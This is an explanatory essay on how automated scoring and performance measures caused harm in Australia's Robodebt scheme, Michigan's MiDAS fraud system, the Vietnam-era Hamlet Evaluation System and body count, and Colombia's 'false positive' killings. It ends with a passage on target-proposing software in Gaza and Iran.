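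The government expected a package of measures in the May 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, and officials expected to recover about A$1.1 billion from them, or roughly A$1,270 each. At the old rate of 20,000 files a year, the reviews would have taken more than 40 years, so the department could deliver the promised savings only if its staff stopped investigating most cases.

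Managers therefore tried to keep recipients from contacting staff. According to the Royal Commission, they left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force recipients to respond online. Recipients had to account for earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

The forecast was also too optimistic. Officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and probably found most of the money. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of selected fraud prevention and compliance budget measures* examined how the departments estimated such savings. It found that they had an agreed method, but suggested that they document the evidence for their main assumptions.

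In 2015 DHS tried the process on 2,600 people. About 60 per cent did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. The Royal Commission concluded that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would therefore probably end in inaccurate debts (reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). Officials drafted a briefing on the results for the head of the department, but according to an internal email, it was not going to her. By late 2016 DHS was sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those it had dealt with.

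### What managers counted

The Royal Commission found that senior staff measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings. A false debt that nobody challenged raised both figures. Throughout 2016 managers told the minister about record numbers of reviews but left out their staff's concerns. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, had warned her superiors early that year that the process did not gather enough information to calculate debts properly. In January 2017 an anonymous employee reported that staff were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence people had already supplied.

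Australia's Department of Human Services said that about 80 per cent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate, and the department objected. But the true error rate could have been much higher, because the 80 per cent included people who never saw the letter. The IRS made a similar mistake when it treated unanswered audit letters as proof that a tax return was wrong.

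### The legal advice

In late 2014, lawyers at DSS warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation, and Morrison approved further work on that basis. But by early March officials had written a Cabinet proposal which said no legislation was necessary. The proposal did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed".

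The plan itself had not changed. To make averaging lawful, Parliament would have had to retrospectively change the conditions under which people had received benefits years earlier. The Royal Commission thought such a bill would certainly have met opposition.

In early 2017, after newspapers reported false debts and a young man's suicide, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme. DSS obtained new advice from one of its own lawyers that DHS could use averaging "as a last resort". The advice cited no legislation or court decision. DSS gave it to the Ombudsman but withheld the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman asked again, DSS supplied the 2014 advice too, but falsely said that DHS had since changed the process to address the concerns raised in it. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 concluded that the system's rules reflected the law, and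 ministers cited this conclusion whenever anyone questioned the scheme.

Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. In March 2017 one of its members ruled that averaging alone was not enough evidence of a debt. DHS did not appeal. It corrected the cases of people who won but kept averaging everyone else's income. This was easier to do because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent DSS draft advice that the practice was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised.

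Two Federal Court challenges forced the government to act. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that averaged tax records could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government stopped relying on averages alone that November, and the court declared one debt calculated this way invalid.

### Refunds, settlements and findings up to 2026

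The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The refunds and write-offs covered some people who had been overpaid, because averaging income could not establish how much anyone owed. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew by July 2017 that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families believed the scheme had contributed.

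Robodebt also lost money. According to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, the government promised savings of A$4.7 billion after extending the scheme to more years, but the scheme saved A$406 million. It cost A$971 million to run and wind back, leaving a net loss of about A$565 million. A minister quoted this net figure from the inquiry in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. It excludes the compensation agreed later.

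The government settled a class action in November 2020, and the Federal Court approved the settlement the following June. The settlement provided A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the Royal Commission revealed how the government had handled the legal advice. The appeal led to a new settlement of A$548.5 million, which SBS's *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* breaks down into A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million for the costs of the appeal.

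The court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered a claim, as The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports, so the average payment should be around A$3,800. Under the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), anyone who had not registered by 6 March 2026 receives nothing, which again put the burden on former recipients to answer official letters.

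The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, an independent federal watchdog. The watchdog's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officials while they prepared the 2015 Cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The watchdog did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because their key admissions were in evidence that a criminal court could not use.

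The watchdog cleared the other four, including Morrison. The Royal Commission had concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the proposal contradicted earlier advice that new legislation was needed. The watchdog blamed the departments for his failure to notice, according to the Kyabram Free Press article *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*. The watchdog's job was to decide whether individuals had acted corruptly, so clearing these four does not vindicate the scheme.

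### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases. The state wanted it to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state later admitted that the system had automatically imposed large fines and penalties and that nobody had checked its conclusions, Bridge Michigan (2024) reports. A state lawyer revealed in court that the agency had also used MiDAS to search for fraud in claims from the previous six years (InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*).

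One of the system's rules spread a worker's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns US$1,300 a week for five weeks, then loses the job and claims unemployment benefit for the remaining eight. The US$6,500 in wages, spread over 13 weeks, comes to US$500 a week, so the claimant seems to have hidden US$500 of earnings in each week on benefit. This accusation of fraud was more serious than Robodebt's accusation of overpayment, because people can be overpaid by honest mistake, but fraud requires intent, which an average cannot show.

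The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) gives the results of the first round of reviews, and the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives those of the second.

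| Review | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round, reported January 2017 | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Second round, progress by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |

The 93 per cent error rate covers fewer than half of the 53,633 cases the software had flagged by the state's first count, though people often quote it as the rate for the whole system. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gives it as the rate for findings that no person had reviewed. The second round therefore probably included cases in which staff had some part. If so, human involvement was associated with fewer errors, though nearly half of the findings were still wrong.

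Wage averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in the second round. The US Department of Labor had since told the agency that it could not prove fraud by averaging wages, so reviewers reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly pay records. Some of the claimants may have hidden wages, but the agency could not prove it.

By August 2017 the agency had finished reviewing 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 85 per cent of the accusations. That figure is hard to reconcile with the second round unless it covers only cases that the software decided alone. Estimates of the number of people falsely accused vary for similar reasons; the Ford School estimates about 40,000.

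The agency had collected money by taking people's wages and tax refunds. It agreed to return US$20.8 million, the best available measure of what it wrongly took, though not of all the penalties it collected. Many people had been unable to contest the accusations in time. In 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not properly notified people accused in 2014, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). When people did appeal, the fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of cases.

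The United Auto Workers union, a legal centre and several of the accused sued, and the agency settled in early 2017 (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017). Another lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, had begun in 2015 and took much longer because the state denied that it owed the victims damages. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled against the state in 2022, and the attorney general then agreed to pay US$20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). A court gave final approval in January 2024. According to the AI Incident Database, the settlement covers only people whose money the state seized on or after 9 March 2015, so it excludes many who lost money earlier.

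### Did automation change the goal?

Australian ministers wanted savings before the software existed, so automation did not give them that aim. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Royal Commission considered the Robodebt proposal "precisely responsive" to the agenda ministers had already set out. Officials at Australia's Department of Human Services designed a new tool to deliver a policy they already had, unlike the ICE managers, who rewrote an existing tool to impose a new policy.

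The government's stated goal was to recover overpayments, which is legitimate and saves money. As long as an officer had to prove each debt, the department could save more only by finding more real overpayments. With averaging, it could record a saving whether or not anyone had been overpaid, so in practice its goal changed from recovering overpayments to raising debts.

The decision rule seems to have caused this change more than the software did. From July 2015, a year before the online system went live, DHS ran a manual version in which staff reviewed the cases and used income averaging when people did not respond. The Royal Commission found that this dramatically increased the department's use of averaging. In 2017 Tudge made staff carry out a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, but this did little good because staff had to apply the same rule, and the unlawful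 debts continued for more than two years. The software did, however, let DHS pursue far more people, and it cut off the conversations in which officers might have learned that a debt was wrong.

There is also some evidence that the scheme outlasted the aim of saving money. DHS had to hire many temporary staff to answer questions, and the scheme carried on even after it became clear that the promised savings would never arrive. Merton's goal displacement could explain this if staff had come to see completing reviews as the purpose of their work. A simpler explanation, which the Royal Commission favoured for some senior officials, is that they feared for their careers if anyone established that the scheme was unlawful.

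The Australian government's main defence was that it had always averaged incomes. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, still describes averaging as a longstanding practice. DHS had long averaged incomes, but before Robodebt it did so seldom and with other evidence. Officials also said they averaged only as a last resort, after people had a chance to correct the figures. But most people in the 2015 trial never responded, and not responding was no evidence of what they had earned.

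Another defence is that the government made an honest mistake. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the first settlement, was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to assume "a stuff-up" over a conspiracy, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). He wrote this before the Royal Commission's investigation, but its findings partly support him. The Commission found no evidence that the two DHS employees who first proposed the scheme knew at the time that averaging was unlawful. They had misread a section of the law that allows averaging in limited circumstances. The later efforts to hide the legal advice are much harder to excuse as a mistake.

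The evidence that the goal changed is weaker for Michigan. The state had wanted revenue from the beginning, and a system that added penalties automatically gave it a financial reason not to look for errors. But the error rates would be just as high if managers had sincerely wanted to catch fraud and bought bad software. The agency said it wanted people to receive the benefits they were entitled to while it remained "vigilant against fraud", and the attorney general, Dana Nessel, described the harm as an "error". To establish that revenue had replaced accuracy as the goal, an investigator would need to know managers' targets and when managers learned that most of the accusations were false.

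## The hamlet security score and the body count in Vietnam

More than forty years before Robodebt, a mainframe computer graded the security of hamlets in South Vietnam, and American planners used the grades to help decide where to bomb. The computer rounded each grade to a whole number, so two almost identical hamlets could receive different grades. Economists later compared such hamlets to measure the effects of the bombing. No similar comparison is available for the war's best-known measure, the count of enemy dead, so the evidence on it comes mainly from documents and from what officers said afterwards.

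### Measuring a war without front lines

The United States wanted South Vietnam to have a stable non-communist government that could survive without large-scale American help. In 1965 it sent about 200,000 troops to fight the North Vietnamese army and the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. It withdrew in January 1973. Many of the Viet Cong were part-time fighters who operated close to their own villages. Each village consisted of several hamlets.

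*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) contrasts Vietnam with Normandy in 1944, where generals could judge progress by the territory their troops had captured. In Vietnam, holding ground did not show who was winning. At a summit in Honolulu in February 1966, the secretaries of defence and state gave the American commander, General William Westmoreland, several goals to use instead. He was to bring more of the population into secure areas, deny bases to the Viet Cong, and destroy enemy forces as fast as the enemy could replace them. Westmoreland gave priority to destroying enemy forces because he thought his troops had to break up the enemy's large units before anyone could make the countryside safe.

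Each part of the American effort had its own favourite measures, according to Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*.

| Organisation | Preferred measures |
|---|---|
| Army | Enemy dead, ratio of American to enemy deaths, days of large operations, ammunition used |
| Air Force | Sorties (flights by single aircraft), tons of bombs dropped |
| Marine Corps | Development aid and work with local security forces |
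| Joint civilian and military agency for rural security | Hamlet security grades |

Ammunition, sorties and bomb tonnage measure effort, and they would rise even if every bomb missed. The number of enemy dead measures a result, but a government can lose popular support while its enemies die in large numbers. The hamlet security score came closest to measuring the stated goal, though a hamlet might be quiet only because American troops were nearby.

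American headquarters collected more than 180 measures, but nobody could make sense of them without a strategy that established which ones mattered most (Askonas, 2017, *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*).

### How 169 answers became one grade

The Hamlet Evaluation System began in January 1967. Every month, American officers advising South Vietnamese district governments used their own judgement to grade each hamlet from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968), in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, compared the advisers' ratings with those of other observers. They found the security ratings reasonably reliable for following trends across a district or the country, but warned that some of the specific ratings were questionable as a guide to an individual hamlet.

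After two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions in the hamlets, the United States hired a consulting firm to design a more objective grading system. From July 1969 the advisers and their subordinates answered 169 questions about security, politics and the economy, some monthly and the rest quarterly. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents.

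The firm sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the computer started by treating all five grades as equally likely. It then applied Bayes's rule, a formula for revising probabilities from evidence, to each answer in turn. It multiplied the probability of each grade by the chance of that answer for a hamlet with that grade, then rescaled the results to add up to 100 per cent.

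The table uses invented figures to show how a submodel with two questions works. In this example, the adviser reports that no insurgents entered the hamlet that month and that the hamlet chief sleeps at home.

| Grade | Points | Chance of "no insurgents" | Chance of "chief sleeps at home" | Probability after both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 90% | 80% | 61.0% |
| B | 4 | 70% | 50% | 29.7% |
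| C | 3 | 40% | 20% | 6.8% |
| D | 2 | 20% | 10% | 1.7% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.8% |

The computer multiplied each grade's points by its final probability and added up the results. In this example the total is 4.48, which rounds down to 4, a B. If the designers had assumed an 85 per cent chance, instead of 80, that the chief of an A hamlet sleeps at home, the same answers would have produced 4.50, which rounds up to 5, an A.

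The designers could easily have been wrong by that much. They got the probabilities for one submodel from a survey of officers that began "you have been selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' estimates varied widely. The designers threw out the most extreme ones and averaged the rest. Some questions appeared in more than one submodel, and the same answer could have different probabilities in each.

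The computer then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until it had a single overall score for the hamlet. For a pair, it took the average and rounded down. Dell and Querubin give a simplified example with only two submodels. One hamlet scores 4.7 and 4.49, which round to 5 and 4. The average of 5 and 4 is 4.5, so the hamlet's overall score is 4. A second hamlet scores 4.7 and 4.5, which both round to 5, so its overall score is 5. A difference of 0.01 on one submodel therefore changes the overall score by a whole grade.

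Large changes in a hamlet's score reflected real changes in security. But the planners who received the printouts could not tell a B hamlet that had just missed an A from one that had almost been rated C.

### Comparing hamlets on either side of a threshold

Commanders planned most air strikes in South Vietnam in advance to use up a quota of sorties, and more than half were not responses to fresh intelligence. Before 1968, planners had to answer detailed questions to assign a sortie. As the air war grew, the military simplified this procedure to assign sorties faster. Planners considered the hamlet's overall security score along with enemy movements, the position of friendly troops and the commander's goals for the region.

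Planners bombed hamlets where the insurgency was already strong, so simply comparing bombed and unbombed hamlets would not show what bombing did. Dell and Querubin instead compared hamlets just below a rounding threshold with hamlets just above one. This required the unrounded scores, which the computer had never printed or saved. Dell and Querubin found the probability tables among uncatalogued papers at an army post in Washington. The advisers' answers had survived on computer tapes that lawyers had subpoenaed in a lawsuit involving IBM. With the tables and the answers, they could recalculate every score.

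The main sample covers about 12,200 hamlets. In the quarter after the computer issued a score, air or artillery fire struck near populated areas in 28 per cent of months on average. Falling just below a threshold raised that share by 5.4 percentage points, though the size of the difference varied between thresholds.

| Threshold | Chance of a strike in a month, just above | Chance of a strike in a month, just below |
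|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 10% |
| B and C | 25% | 30% |
| C and D | 50% | 50% |
| D and E | 55% | Nearly 75% |

The two groups of hamlets had been much alike before they received their scores, and planners had bombed them about equally often. In the system's 1969 trial run, the computer calculated scores but the agency did not circulate them, and hamlets just below a threshold were no more likely to come under fire afterwards than those just above it. If some hidden difference between the hamlets had led planners to bomb one group more, it should have done so in 1969 too, so the score's influence on planners is a much better explanation.

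Dell and Querubin also checked whether the score affected hamlets in other ways, and found no immediate difference at the thresholds in ground operations, naval attacks, local defence forces or development teams. Any later difference between the hamlets therefore probably came from the strikes.

### What the strikes did

Supporters of heavy bombing expected it to kill insurgents, deter villagers from helping them, and drive the rural population into government-controlled towns. Dell and Querubin estimated how a hamlet that suffered an average amount of bombing until the American withdrawal differed from one that was not bombed.

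| Outcome | Average across the sample | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
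| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Participation in non-communist civic organisations | 29% | −13 points |

Bombing strengthened the insurgents and weakened the local government that the United States was trying to build. Guerrilla squads consisted of people from the village, so the rise in their activity cannot simply mean that existing fighters had moved in from elsewhere. Security in neighbouring areas showed little sign of the improvement that would be expected if bombing one village had frightened people in the next. Fewer people left for the towns than some American strategists had hoped.

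These estimates are scaled up from a small difference. Over the rest of the war, falling just below a threshold raised the share of months with strikes by 4.4 percentage points. The published results imply that it also raised the chance of an active guerrilla squad by about 4.5 points, or roughly one point for each extra point of strikes. At the average level of bombing, strikes occurred in 26 per cent of months, which gives the estimate of 27 points. Scaling up also magnifies any error in the small difference. With the usual margin of error, the estimate for guerrilla squads ranges from about 5 to 49 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The results for Viet Cong attacks and civic organisations narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

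Anger at civilian deaths most likely caused the backlash. Half of the bombs from the F-105, a common bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target, so a bomb aimed at a Viet Cong position could hit somebody's house. One man joined the fighting in the South after an American bomb killed his fiancée. Bombing also made people poorer, which may have made joining the insurgents more attractive, but the evidence for economic effects is weaker.

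### How bombing led to more bombing

The guerrilla squads that formed after a strike also affected the hamlet's next score. Suppose two hamlets are equally safe, but rounding gives one an A and the other a B. Planners are more likely to bomb the one with the B. Some of its residents then join the Viet Cong, and the American adviser accurately reports the new guerrilla squad. The hamlet's next score falls, this time because it has become more dangerous, making another bombing more likely. Dell and Querubin found that a single score just below a threshold was followed by heavier bombing for the rest of the American war.

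Nobody had to cheat for this to happen. The adviser reported accurately, the computer applied its rules, and the planners sent aircraft where they had reason to expect insurgents. The planners' mistake was to believe that bombing a less secure hamlet would make it more secure. The score estimated how dangerous a hamlet was, but not what a strike would do to it, which planners also needed to know. The child-protection score in Colorado had the same limitation, but social workers there could judge what an investigation would achieve. A planner in Vietnam with a quota of sorties to assign had less opportunity to judge what a strike would achieve.

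The loop also made the policy hard to evaluate from inside. An official who looked only at the printouts would have seen that the most heavily bombed hamlets had the lowest scores, and could have concluded that the air force was choosing its targets well. When firepower failed to end the war quickly, military leaders argued that they had not used enough of it.

### What the rounding cannot show

The study provides strong evidence about hamlets that planners bombed only because of a slightly lower score. It does not apply to places where planners had detailed intelligence about an important target, because they would have bombed those whatever the score, and bombing may have worked better there. Most hamlets in the sample were near the upper thresholds and only 3 per cent were near the threshold between D and E, so the study provides little evidence about the most dangerous places. Advisers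 did not collect answers for hamlets under Viet Cong control.

Dell and Querubin's measure of strikes also combines air attacks with artillery fire. They could not completely separate the two, but they think the effects came mainly from air attacks because the score made no difference to ground operations. Air force records of where bombs fell, though incomplete, support this view.

Most of the results come from the questionnaire that produced the scores. American advisers might have exaggerated Viet Cong activity in bombed hamlets to justify the strikes, or played it down to suggest that the strikes were working. Other evidence makes such bias less of a concern. American units later fought more often near hamlets just below the thresholds, and residents of those hamlets reported more Viet Cong terrorism in surveys by Vietnamese interviewers. The estimated effects were also similar in the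 year after the Americans left, when South Vietnamese officials kept collecting the answers and American advisers no longer had anything to justify.

The design also cannot show whether the scoring system made the war more destructive. All the hamlets in the comparison had scores, and planners had a quota of sorties to use. Without the scores, they might have dropped as many bombs on other hamlets, perhaps with worse results. Unlike current software that proposes targets, the Hamlet Evaluation System only rated how secure each hamlet was, and people decided how to respond.

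The same study also compares bombing with other methods. The Marine Corps commanded the northernmost military region of South Vietnam, where it placed small units in villages and built schools, roads and hospitals. The Army commanded the neighbouring region and relied on firepower. Hamlets just inside the Marine region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks and had better schools and health care. People in the Marine region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. The two services differed in other ways, such as how long officers stayed in combat posts, so their methods may not explain all of these differences. The comparison also can't show whether the Marines' approach was better than staying out of the war.

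### Counting the dead

Westmoreland's plan depended on reaching the "crossover point", when the enemy would lose fighters faster than it could replace them. The body count measured only the losses. If American forces killed 1,000 fighters in a month and the enemy recruited 1,200, even an accurate count would have looked like success while the enemy grew by 200. According to Askonas, American commanders badly underestimated how many casualties the enemy would accept and how well it could limit its losses by choosing when to fight. Bombing that drove villagers to join the Viet Cong would have increased enemy recruitment while also raising the body count.

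Historians disagree about how inaccurate the count was. Dell and Querubin treat it with caution because it was exaggerated and mixed civilians with insurgents. Askonas, who draws on Daddis's research, thinks the headquarters total was probably within 15 or 20 per cent of actual enemy losses. He points out that more of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments of deaths were more cautious, than from small infantry patrols.

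A total can be accurate even if many of the individual reports are false. Suppose soldiers kill 100 fighters but find only 70 of the bodies, then count 30 dead villagers as fighters. The reported total of 100 enemy dead is correct, but 30 of those counted were civilians. An accurate total therefore doesn't show whether the body count encouraged soldiers to shoot civilians or to lie about them.

Some of the best evidence on false reporting comes from the generals. In 1974 Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general turned political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. He published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*. According to Frank Jones of the US Army War College, 64 per cent of the generals replied. Of those, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and one general called the false reporting "a blot on the honor of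 the Army". Fifty-five per cent said that the ratio of enemy to American deaths was a misleading way to estimate progress.

Kinnard promised the generals anonymity, which made it easier to be candid about a practice that reflected badly on their own commands. But they were giving opinions about a war that had gone badly, and the answer "often inflated" does not show by how much. More than a third of the generals did not reply, and their views may have differed. The generals may also not have known what they were supposed to be measuring, since 68 per cent said the war's objectives had been unclear to some degree.

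The body count may have led troops to kill people to raise it, which is more serious than inflating it on paper. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether it had encouraged troops to break the rules on whom they could attack, and found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation, according to Dell and Querubin, who draw on the historian Nick Turse's work. This was a judgement about the incentive, not about how many people had died because of it. The rules themselves were loose. Troops could attack a village without warning if any fire came from near it, and they could fire on anyone in areas called free-fire zones. In Kinnard's survey, only 19 per cent of the generals said that everyone in the chain of command had followed the rules carefully before the public learned of the My Lai massacre in November 1969.

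Officers' careers strengthened the incentive. An officer usually commanded a field unit for six or twelve months, which was too short to build up a local government or win a district's trust. Askonas argues that the count of enemy dead was the one measure an ambitious officer could reliably improve before his superiors evaluated him. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's model, in which workers neglect whatever the employer does not measure.

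In the most notorious case, Major General Julian Ewell's 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead during an operation called Speedy Express but recovered only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Recovering so few weapons suggests that many of the dead were unarmed, although insurgents may have carried away or hidden some weapons. The officials responsible for rural security complained that the operation had undone years of their work, but the Army then promoted Ewell.

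### Killings for reward in Colombia

American records do not allow a clean test of whether rewards for enemy dead led soldiers to kill more civilians. Colombia provides better evidence. Its armed forces introduced strong rewards for results against guerrillas, and soldiers killed civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these victims "false positives".

Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues (2020), in *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives*, found that while the rewards were in force, these "false positive" killings rose more in municipalities with weak courts and in those where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades. Colonels still hope for promotion to general, so they have more to gain from impressive results than generals do. Weak courts made it less likely that anyone would catch them. More intense fighting everywhere would not obviously explain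 why the killings rose more under colonels than under generals.

In municipalities with more colonels, security did not discernibly improve during the period of strong rewards, and the local courts deteriorated. The study by Acemoglu and colleagues was observational, and the army might have sent more colonels to places that were already different. But the pattern closely fits Donald Campbell's warning that pressure on an indicator can damage the work being measured as well as the statistics.

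The Colombian findings make the Army lawyer's suspicion about Vietnam more believable, although the two reward systems were not identical. They also suggest that an investigator should look for the worst abuses among commanders with the most to gain from promotion and in places where nobody independent examines the bodies.

### Did advisers inflate the hamlet scores?

The advisers who graded hamlets had reason to exaggerate too, since a rising score would suggest they were doing their jobs well. David Donovan, who had watched advisers collect the answers in Vietnam, wrote in a 1985 memoir that overworked advisers rushed the task or left it to subordinates. He also claimed that they raised their answers over time to create an appearance of progress.

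Dell and Querubin doubt that his experience was typical, because the scores tended to fall during the period they studied. This is good evidence that advisers didn't manufacture steady progress everywhere, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration. If a hamlet's true score fell from 4 to 3 and its adviser reported 3.5, the reported score would have fallen but still been too high.

Pool and colleagues had looked for inflation in the original system and found none. If advisers wanted to leave with a record of improvement, one would expect their ratings to drift upwards during their tours, but they did not. The fieldwork began in August 1967, almost two years before the revised system, so it can't show what happened later.

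The revised system was hard to manipulate at the thresholds. The probability tables were secret, and an adviser would have needed a mainframe to work out which answers would turn a 4.49 into a 4.5. Dell and Querubin found no suspicious cluster of hamlets just above the thresholds, which supports their comparison of nearly identical hamlets. This does not show that the answers were honest, because an adviser who wanted a better score could have described the hamlet as safer than it was.

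Even honestly reported scores could mislead the officials who used them. Daddis, in a 2011 book that Dell and Querubin quote, blamed the failure on officials who relied on summary statistics without working out what these implied about whether their policies were succeeding, rather than on "a lack of effort" by the people who gathered the data. Robert Komer, who had run the agency responsible for the scores, made a similar criticism in 1970, calling Vietnam the "least solidly analyzed conflict in living memory".

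The evidence on bombing supports Daddis. The hamlet data were good enough for economists to discover, decades later, that the strikes were strengthening the Viet Cong. Officials at the time had the same answers on tape and could have compared hamlets just above and below a threshold. They used the scores to choose where to bomb, but do not seem to have used them to check whether the bombing worked. Daddis's explanation fits the body count less well, because rewarding high counts affected how units fought as well as how headquarters interpreted the results.

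Measurement alone did not give the Army its preference for firepower. Dell and Querubin trace the preference for large operations back to the American Civil War, and they see the Army's favourite measures as a reflection of it. Daddis also rejects the familiar account that the Army judged the war simply by counting bodies. The body count probably strengthened an existing habit, particularly among field commanders whose careers depended on quick results. The evidence changed some minds, including that of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who had brought so much measurement to the war. He began urging President Johnson to find a way out as early as 1966.

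### Choosing a measure in wartime

Headquarters needed some way to follow the war, and every available measure had faults. Blanken and Lepore (2015), in *Performance measurement in military operations*, model a superior who picks one of several imperfect measures to assess a military operation carried out by a subordinate. The measure gives the superior information about the operation, but it also gives the subordinate an incentive to pursue whatever is measured. The most informative measure may also create the worst incentive.

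The superior is also unsure what kind of subordinate is in charge and what kind of war the unit is fighting. Counting enemy dead might push an officer who avoids contact with the enemy to fight, but make an aggressive one reckless. It might be useful against regular troops but harmful in a district full of part-time guerrillas. Blanken and Lepore show that under some conditions this uncertainty leads the superior to choose a measure that produces pathological behaviour.

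An invented example shows how a sensible superior could choose to reward the body count. Suppose 70 per cent of districts face mainly regular enemy units and the rest face guerrillas, but headquarters cannot tell which are which. Rewarding enemy dead improves the situation by 10 points in the first kind of district and worsens it by 15 in the second. The average gain is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5 points. Rewarding good local government gains 2 points everywhere. Headquarters therefore chooses the body count, although it does serious harm in three districts out of ten. If headquarters could tell the districts apart, it could reward enemy dead in the first kind and good government in the second, for an average gain of 7.6 points.

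In the example, knowing more about the districts helps far more than applying a slightly better measure to all of them. The war in Vietnam included both kinds of fighting. Askonas argues that the body count gave useful information about battles with large North Vietnamese and Viet Cong units, and that it did harm when officers in the field treated it as their main measure of success. He adds that the figures would have remained valuable if headquarters had collected them in complete secrecy. That was hardly possible, because the officers who reported the dead were the same officers the Army judged by the count.

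Pool and colleagues suggested a more practical way to separate the information from the incentive. In 1968 they recommended that the military evaluate district advisers on the candour and accuracy of their reports instead of on progress, and that advisers should not have to justify a lower grade. An adviser would then have nothing to gain from an optimistic answer. But superiors can reward accuracy only if they can check the reports independently, so the military would have had to send people to the hamlets.

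## Software that proposes military targets in Gaza and Iran

The Hamlet Evaluation System graded hamlets, and American planners then chose where to bomb. Israeli and American forces now use software that also proposes targets, far faster than their staffs could find them by hand. Speed is useful because a missile launcher may move before analysts finish discussing it. But once a command can produce hundreds of targets a day, it may start to judge itself by how many it produces.

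The use of targeting software in Gaza and Iran is harder to investigate than the bombing of South Vietnam, because neither government has released records like the tapes Dell and Querubin used to reconstruct the hamlet scores. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous officers, a few journalists and official statements.

### Where human approval comes in

Before an air strike, military staff have to find a possible target, confirm what it is, choose a weapon, estimate how many civilians the strike might kill and get a commander's approval. Decision-support software does parts of this work. Some programs search drone and satellite images for vehicles or weapons. Others combine intelligence records into a score for a person or a building. Language models, the software behind chatbots, can sort reports and help rank the results. The staff then get a list of proposed targets, sometimes with a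 suggested weapon for each.

The Israeli and American armed forces both say that a person makes the final decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), the UN definition of an autonomous weapon covers only a system that both selects and strikes a target. Target-finding software would therefore fall outside the autonomous weapons treaty that governments were considering at the United Nations in November 2026.

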